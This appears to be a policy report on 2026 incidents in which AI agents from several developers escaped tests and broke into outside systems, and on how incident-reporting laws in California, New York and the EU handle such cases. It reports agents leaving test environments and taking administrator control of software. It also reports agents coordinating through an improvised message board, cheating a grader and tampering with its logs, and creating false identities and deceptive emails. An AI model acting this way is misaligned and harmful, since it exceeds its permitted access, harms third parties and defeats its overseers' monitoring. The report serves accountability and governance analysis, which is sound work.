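The August report covered the institute's own cybersecurity evaluations in July. Nolan reports that two models took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations during these tests, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions included creating false identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards, so the results don't show how the models behave for ordinary customers. It also explained that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours and were not separate incidents.

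The comparison between the two models calls for caution because nineteen is a count rather than a rate, and a model that spent longer in the tests had more chances to misbehave. The institute's researchers did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets. The institute is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

This publication is the best evidence of the institute's independence. It embarrassed two companies whose cooperation the institute needs, as well as the institute itself, whose safeguards had failed to prevent the actions. An agency that mainly wanted to look competent would have had good reason not to publish.

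### What an outsider can check

The American and British governments both dealt with Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, so their approaches can be compared unusually directly. American officials worked with Anthropic on the security of Mythos 5 and with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6, as Forlini reports, but CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments. The White House's testing framework was also still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A water company, for example, would have to rely on the British report for a government account of how either model behaved.

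| What an outsider might ask | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does the government test? | Those above a classified cyber threshold, if the developer agrees, and others under CAISSI's agreements | Those that developers agree to provide |
| What did the tests find? | CAISSI has stopped publishing its assessments | Selected results, some with figures |
| What were the conditions? | Not published for the classified tests | Outlined, including whether safeguards were on |
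| Who gets early access through the government's review? | The government withholds the names | No equivalent list in the two publications |

Even in Britain, outsiders have to trust UK AISI more than they can check it. Nobody can repeat the July tests without versions of the models that have the same safeguards switched off. Outsiders also can't tell whether the results UK AISI publishes are typical of those it keeps private. De Mooy wants yearly figures from the American government on how many models it reviewed and with what outcome. Such figures would help outsiders judge whether published results are typical in either country.

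The British publications weaken one argument for American secrecy, that publishing any result at all would give attackers the test. An attacker who knew the number and kind of unauthorised actions in the July tests, and that important safeguards were off, would still not know how to make a model repeat those actions. The American government may have other reasons to keep its results private, such as hiding from China how far ahead American models are.

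## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who was told, and when

AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. Unlike a capability finding, each break-in had a date and at least one victim, so it should have been obvious whom to tell first. Yet in one case the victim told the public before the developer realised its own models were responsible. In another, the developer knew for at least four weeks before telling the victim.

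In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. A few weeks earlier, an unreleased OpenAI model researching medicine spending had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Google's Gemini also hacked multiple systems, as The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. Those breaches happened in May, and Google confirmed them in September after a press report.

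| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Anthropic's three organisations | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time | From April | May |
| Developer noticed | 19 July, and made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 12 August | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Developer told the affected party | 20 July | 10 September | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| A government heard | By 16 July, from Hugging Face | 10 September, from OpenAI | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
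| The public heard | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 24 September | 30 July | September |
| Who disclosed first | The victim | Australia's prime minister | The developer | The press |
| Event to detection | 8 days | Up to 54 days | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Detection to notice | 1 day | At least 29 days | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Event to first public account | 5 days | 97 days | About three to four months | About four months |

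The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Most of the Medicare dates come from emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out these messages day by day. The model entered the portal at about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives the date as 18 July. This is almost certainly a mistake, because OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) also places the breach in June.

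Without detection dates, it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic and Google were slow to notice their breaches or slow to disclose them. The dates for the two OpenAI cases are good enough to separate the delay in detection from the delay in disclosure.

### Hugging Face: the victim disclosed first

OpenAI had warnings well before the attack. By 26 May, agents in its research systems were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed both around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a test of hacking ability. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

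A second alert came on 5 July, after a piece of internal software crashed. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down that day, and on 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw that had allowed the takeover to JFrog, the company that makes the software. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

The vendor therefore learned of the flaw within about a day, as coordinated vulnerability disclosure recommends. But according to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' improvised message board or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The company apparently had no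 routine for reporting that its agents were cooperating in unintended ways, although it had one for reporting software flaws.

The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It did not know who was responsible but had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

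On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later a new alert led OpenAI's responders to more unexpected behaviour inside the company. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them, and had found an OpenAI address in its own investigation. The two companies compared notes privately and worked out that they were probably investigating the same event.

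OpenAI told the public the next day, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as the source, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's public notice probably helped OpenAI discover this sooner, since its staff knew of an unexplained attack to compare with their own evidence. But the notice may not have been essential, because OpenAI's own alert led to the stored credentials, which would have given the company a reason to call Hugging Face anyway.

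The public account changed over the following weeks. In late July Hugging Face published a technical report, and Fortune (2026) drew on it to describe the models as looking for answers to a test rather than trying to do damage. On 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI revealed that the agents had coordinated through their message board. It also corrected its earlier statements, for instance reporting that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues that such changes are not evidence of failure as long as a company dates them. That seems right, because a company that expects criticism for every correction will delay publishing until it is sure its account is final.

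### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), a 91-page report came out the same day from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. OpenAI had also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

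Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

This limited access still revealed a good deal. Greenblatt writes in a summary of the findings that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used the message board. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with its logs. This is more worrying than the July account of models searching for an answer key, because it means the agents were working together to deceive the system that graded them.

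The investigators saw much less of what happened before and after. Greenblatt says OpenAI defined the incident as running from 7 to 13 July, while Redwood's copy of the report by Wijk and colleagues lists the dates in scope as 26 June to 13 July. Both date ranges exclude the first signs of trouble, in May, and the events of 19 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and set off the alert that led to the discovery. OpenAI covers both in its own report, but readers have only the company's account of them.

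According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a full investigation would require outsiders to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar events. The most demanding version would involve training a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Only the developer has the computers and data for that, so an outside team would depend on the company's help even if a law gave it the right to investigate.

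A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of taking credit for the investigation's independence while setting very restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like the National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, along with full editorial control. The complaint about scope is fair, because OpenAI chose the dates for an investigation of itself. The complaint about editorial control has less support, given the investigators' statement about what OpenAI removed.

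Because its scope was narrow, the investigation also could not uncover other break-ins. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, two weeks before the reports came out. Services Australia, which runs Medicare, heard about the breach 15 days after the reports came out.

### The Medicare portal: an email to a public inbox

OpenAI had given the model an ordinary research task, to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model could not find the figure in published statistics, it tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then broke into the Medicare portal and ran commands there. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later statement that the model also retrieved internal files, credentials and summary statistics,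 but no individual patient's records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive".

OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review billions of earlier test and training runs. In the same review, it found activity at three other Australian bodies, and the cases varied a lot. The one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare was closer to a near miss than to the Medicare break-in, because the model's attempts to get past access controls failed and what it downloaded seems to have been public already.

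At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability". It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. They missed the message that day and found it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September. The agency's security team began checking the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday 15 September. It took the portal offline at 6 p.m., about half an hour after telling the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency.

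The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had the most reason to care that an AI model had done this, learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon someone in the responsible minister's office asked whether the agency had contacted the institute. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of information security, replied that it had not, because his team had concentrated on checking and fixing the flaw. The minister's office suggested telling the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". But the institute's manager contacted McDonald first.

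OpenAI and Services Australia both handled the breach as an ordinary software flaw. OpenAI's staff wrote to a technical team, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. Those steps were reasonable for a flaw in a website that held summary statistics. But they did not address the more unusual fact that a model had broken into a foreign government's system without being told to, and neither organisation seems to have had a procedure for passing that on.

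By then Australian officials were worried that OpenAI would go public before the government did. The company had just disclosed six incidents in other countries and promised to publish new ones within six business days if they were ready, or 12 if they needed a little more investigation. McDonald planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about Medicare without mutual agreement. The government held a technical briefing with the company on 22 September and only then felt confident that it knew what the model had done, according to the minister, Katy Gallagher. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two days later, after a phone call with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He said the company had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way.

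### OpenAI's testimony in Sydney

OpenAI published an apology on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated it on 6 October at a hearing of the Australian parliament's joint committee on AI. Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reported that a separate Senate inquiry had also asked Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to appear.

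Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had waited to give notice because it wanted to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had learned it was better to give notice "even with partial information". When asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said staff had wanted to reach their technical counterparts, and that this was "not good enough", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*.

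The notice seems to have been inaccurate despite the wait. The email of 10 September said OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. If four weeks of checking could miss that, Services Australia would have lost very little by getting an incomplete warning in mid-August, and it could have closed the portal and searched its own logs.

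The size of OpenAI's remaining backlog doesn't explain the 29 days after 12 August, because its security team had already written up the Medicare breach as an incident by that date. The company's wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data, used around 7,000 specialised processors and cost more than $500,000 a day. A review that large does need some sorting before anyone sends a notice, or organisations will get warnings about harmless visits to public web pages. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

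Kwon also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. The Australian government is investigating why its security agencies missed the breach and whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Whatever it finds, Kwon's admission supports some leniency towards developers that report their own breaches, because a victim that cannot detect a breach depends on the developer to report it.

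### Late detection and late notice

A duty to report can shorten only the time between discovery and notice. If a rule had required OpenAI to tell Services Australia within 72 hours of 12 August, the notice would have arrived by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the model would still have broken in up to 54 days before OpenAI noticed, and the email might still have sat in the same inbox.

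The same rule would not have saved any time after the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection. The rule might have helped more if it had covered what happened inside OpenAI beforehand. On 5 July responders knew that agents had taken administrator control of internal software, which was already an incident in the sense that an AI system had acted outside its limits. A report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. An agency would probably not have done much in three days, but someone at OpenAI would have had to explain the agents' behaviour in writing, and OpenAI's leaders might have learned about the message board in time to stop the tests before the attack.

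Only better monitoring shortens the time to detection. OpenAI told Australia that its current systems would have caught the Medicare activity and flagged it for urgent review by staff. This is the company's own claim, but some evidence supports it. Kwon said that in the week before the hearing, live monitoring had allowed OpenAI to tell the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours.

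If a reporting deadline starts at discovery, a developer that never searches its old records never has anything to report. OpenAI learned about the Medicare incident because it looked, and then took most of the blame for what it found. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no Australian cases. Outsiders can't verify either company's search. A reporting law would work better if it also required developers to monitor their agents and keep the records, so that searching less did not become the easiest way to comply.

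### What secrecy protected and what publicity produced

Hugging Face had good reason to keep quiet for a few days while it shut the agents out and replaced stolen credentials. JFrog's customers needed a patch before anyone described the flaws in its software. Once that work was done, secrecy could mainly protect OpenAI's reputation, along with some technical details that another attacker might reuse. OpenAI eventually published many such details itself, after working with JFrog on the repairs.

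In the Medicare case, it made sense to keep the flaw from the public until the portal went offline on 15 September. But withholding it from Services Australia protected nobody, because the flaw stayed open for more than a month after OpenAI knew about it, and anyone else could have found it in that time. The government's own silence from 15 to 24 September is easier to defend because officials were establishing what had happened, though they had largely done so by the technical briefing, two days before the silence ended.

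The three organisations breached in the Anthropic incidents have not been publicly named. That may spare them embarrassment, or further attacks while they make repairs, but their customers cannot know that they should change a password or ask what the models took. The names may be worth withholding for a while, but publishing the dates when Anthropic found the breaches and told the victims would not help attackers. Publishing the missing Gemini dates would not help them either, and would show whether Google had kept the breaches quiet or failed to notice them.

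Publicity about the Hugging Face attack seems to have led companies to search further. Anthropic reviewed its transcripts because a competitor's agents had attacked another company, and it might never have heard about that attack through private channels. OpenAI would probably have done some kind of review anyway, since its own alerts had exposed the problem, but outside attention made it harder to stop at one incident. That review led to the notices to more than 100 organisations.

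In Australia, the private email was enough to get the portal closed. The apology, the hearing and OpenAI's promise to notify victims immediately came after the public announcement. The government is now considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. OpenAI also told Australians that it had paused tool-use training and evaluation for its most capable models, although incidents elsewhere contributed to that decision.

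Publicity also exposed the government's delays. On 23 November Gallagher released almost 100 pages of internal messages at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Until then, most criticism had been about how long OpenAI took to write to Services Australia. The messages showed that after OpenAI wrote, the government took nine days to tell its own AI Safety Institute.

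## Laws that require incident reports: California, New York and the European Union

When OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, the United States had no general federal law requiring such reports. California and the European Union (EU) already required AI developers to report some incidents, and a New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. All three have a receiving body and a deadline for reports. But they apply only to events serious enough to meet a legal definition, and it is doubtful whether any of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 met it.

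### What California counts as a critical safety incident

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect the following January. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not they sell them. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
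- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

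Only the fourth kind of incident can clearly be reported before anyone is harmed. That fits badly with the law's preamble, which says that reporting should help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. The tester's finding in the water-company case would not qualify, because the model followed its instructions and deceived nobody. The developer might have to mention the result when it released the model, since large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. But the California State Assembly's analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standard for such disclosures, so a summary could leave out the six successes in twenty runs.

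### Who in California sees the reports

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to OES needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later, so it has little reason to wait for all the facts, as OpenAI did before telling Australia.

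OES must review developers' reports and may review reports from the public. The law does not require OES to investigate, repeat a test or warn anyone, and it does not require the developer to tell the victim.

Large developers also have to send OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, either every three months or on another "reasonable" schedule they set. California therefore already gets some of the regular reporting on companies' internal models that the America First Policy Institute wants for the federal government. The summaries are also a second way for a capability finding to reach OES, because the developer in the water-company case might have to describe the danger in them even if it never sold the model. OES must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know.

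The public can't obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries through records requests. OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The copies legislators receive may be redacted, according to CalMatters (2025). The law doesn't mention sending reports to foreign governments or other developers, which might need to check for the same fault.

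From 2027 OES will also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, a count of two incidents would identify the companies involved if two had already admitted to break-ins that year. An account of what went wrong would be more useful than a count, but OES has to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or security.

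The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report for up to $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI's search of its old test runs cost every two days. A developer is "large" if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report but faces no fine under this law if it doesn't.

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, if they warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. The tester in the water-company case works for an outside firm, so the protection probably doesn't apply.

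### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the act's definition of an incident is essentially the same as California's. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with the same deadline and start date as New York's.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a wider definition, which included cases where a model acted without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The attack on Hugging Face could well have met that test without anyone being hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's. The maximum fines also fell, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million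 to $3 million for later ones.

According to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a new state agency called DIGIT will monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang object to using the cost and computing power of training to decide which models the law covers, because an AI agent's danger also depends on what tools it has, where it runs and how much it can do without human approval. A company can build a dangerous agent on a small open model, which the law would not cover. Once someone has downloaded an open model, its developer may never learn what it did. Matias and Zhang therefore want duties for the businesses that build and run agents as well as for the companies that train the underlying models.

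### The European duty and its voluntary deadlines

The EU's AI Act applies to more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the developer of such a model must track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". Reports go to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Commission has published a template for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

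The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper says that many of these terms are undefined or vague, and that industry has widely criticized this.

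The specific deadlines come from the EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show how they will meet their legal duties. A signatory must send its first report within:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

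The time limit starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. This series of reports is more useful than California's single report, because the first can be short and later ones have their own due dates. However, the Act's list of harms has no category matching the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches, and this difference became important after the Hugging Face attack.

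Before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Unlike OES, it enforces the rules as well as receiving reports. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it and appoint independent experts to help, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In the most extreme case, it can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. These powers let it check a company's account, but also give companies a reason to be careful about what they volunteer.

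Article 78 of the Act requires officials who receive information to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU, for example to warn an ally, only if an agreement that provides adequate protection is already in place.

Member states keep control of their national security. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European army used a general commercial model, the exemption would cover the army's system but not the product sold to everyone else. An intelligence service that discovered a dangerous capability in a commercial model would have no duty under Article 55 to tell the AI Office, because that duty falls on the developer.

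| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or deception of the developer that shows greater catastrophic risk | Essentially California's definition | Death, serious harm, infrastructure disruption or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the Code |
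| Recipient | OES, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour case | DIGIT | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Secrecy | Exempt from public-records law, with an anonymised annual report | Unconfirmed | Officials must protect trade secrets and security interests |
| Onward sharing | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Unconfirmed | National authorities, and foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |
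| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Why California did not count the Hugging Face attack

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a state assembly hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither gave a detailed legal explanation.

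Most of the decision follows from the text. The break-in had two features of a catastrophic risk, because the agents escaped OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out three of the four kinds of incident.

The fourth kind, deception of the developer, is harder to rule out. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had tried to deceive the system that scored them and to tamper with its logs. The law makes an exception only for evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI's was designed to test hacking ability. Mission Local overstates the exception when it describes the law as covering only events outside an evaluation, which would exclude the whole attack.

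The decision then depends on whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OES could reasonably answer that trying to cheat on a test is very different from killing 50 people. But hundreds of agents had worked together to attack a real company and mislead the system grading them, which suggests that the usual controls might also fail when the stakes are higher. The investigators' evidence, which came out 16 days after Snow spoke, made the case for reporting stronger but not conclusive. OES has not publicly explained why the evidence was insufficient.

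A faster deadline would have made little difference here, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly a day after connecting its agents to the attack. In the Medicare case, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But the report would have gone to a US state agency, which would have had to decide whether to tell anyone in Australia.

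Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. The bill would have required large developers to undergo yearly outside audits and be able to shut down their models. Wiener had an interest in defending his bill, especially while running for Congress, but his claim is plausible because SB 1047, like New York's original bill, counted some events in which a model acted without a user's request as incidents. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but since the attack it has called for California to strengthen SB 53.

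The threshold also makes it hard to tell whether anyone is obeying the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". If OES receives no reports, that could mean nothing reportable happened or companies failed to report it, and the public can't see the office's files to find out. California's attorney general has opened his own investigation of the OpenAI attack. Fischer and Presta point out that charges under the main federal hacking law would be difficult because prosecutors must prove that someone intentionally accessed a computer without permission.

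### What the notice to Brussels led to

OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office. By 31 July both OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their incidents, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The duty to report had applied for almost a year, but the Commission gained the power to investigate and impose fines only on 2 August, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. So when the agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the Commission could not yet punish a developer for failing to report.

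Later that month the Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the new powers. In one set, described in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and how they monitored models already on sale. It sent a second set, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies, so the August requests were not only a reaction to the attack. Such requests are a preliminary step, but a company can be fined for an incomplete or misleading answer.

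In October, the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic to ask for more detail about the break-ins and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. It had found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* later cited unnamed sources who said the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, though the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not announced any finding that either company broke the law, though some news reports have called its inquiries an investigation.

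OpenAI may not have had to report the attack. Fischer and Presta say it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident, because it did not kill or injure anyone, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. Commission guidelines list cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue that this attack was reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI had a good reason to report under either reading because it has signed the Code, which lists cyberattacks explicitly, but a company that had not signed could more easily have chosen not to report.

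A second dispute is over whether the Act covers models in testing. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but argues that they begin to apply if a model escapes from the test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale.

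The official's reading makes sense as policy, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model has a launch date. The text supports it less well, because an accident doesn't obviously turn an internal test into a planned test in real-world conditions. The exemption also helps OpenAI less with GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale in July, than with the unreleased model that took part. Courts may have to settle the question. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website in May, so it could come up again soon.

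The notice to Brussels therefore led to discussions and then formal questions, which is more than happened in California. It did not automatically lead to an independent investigation or to sharing the lessons with other developers. The AI Office can evaluate the models with outside experts, but the Act does not require it to. The process can also be slow. The Commission was still asking for basic details in October, although OpenAI's own outside investigators had published their findings on 26 August.

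### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 Zaheed Kara proposed changes to these laws in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a research organisation that studies AI governance. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
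4. Make it easier to attribute an agent's actions reliably.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early, candid reports by testing safe harbours.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The recommendation on near misses would change the most. The term has no settled definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near misses as a type of incident, while many official schemes treat them separately. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal software on 5 July harmed nobody outside the company, so a rule based on harm would not have covered the most useful warning before the attack on Hugging Face.

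The second recommendation would matter more in Europe than in California. SB 53 already applies to models that a company uses only internally, and its reporting form must cover internal use. The Hugging Face attack fell outside its reporting requirement mainly because the harm was too small. In the EU, a clear rule for testing and internal use would end the argument over the research exemption and spare companies from guessing how the Commission will read the Act after an incident.

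For the third, a law would have to give investigators more access than OpenAI allowed. Mission Local reports that the outside investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. A company's own account is least reliable on those subjects. In 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed an independent investigation agency and a mix of mandatory, voluntary and public reporting. The AI Office could do part of such an agency's job now if it used its power to appoint outside experts and published their findings.

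The fourth and fifth recommendations deal with evidence. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it several days before it knew whose agent it was, and a reliable way to trace agents would have shortened that gap. Preserving data would help with attacks discovered months later. SB 53 requires developers to keep unredacted copies of the documents they publish for five years, but it has no similar rule for records of what an agent did. Matias and Zhang add that training can reward models for misleading the people who test or investigate them, so investigators would need records of an agent's actions as well as its own explanation of them.

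### The cost of reporting more

The usual objection to mandatory near-miss reporting, made by the Frontier Model Forum, is that serious events would get lost among trivial ones. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a compromise in which companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reports of near misses and operational failures would remain voluntary. This would limit the number of reports, but reporting the Hugging Face attack would still have been voluntary.

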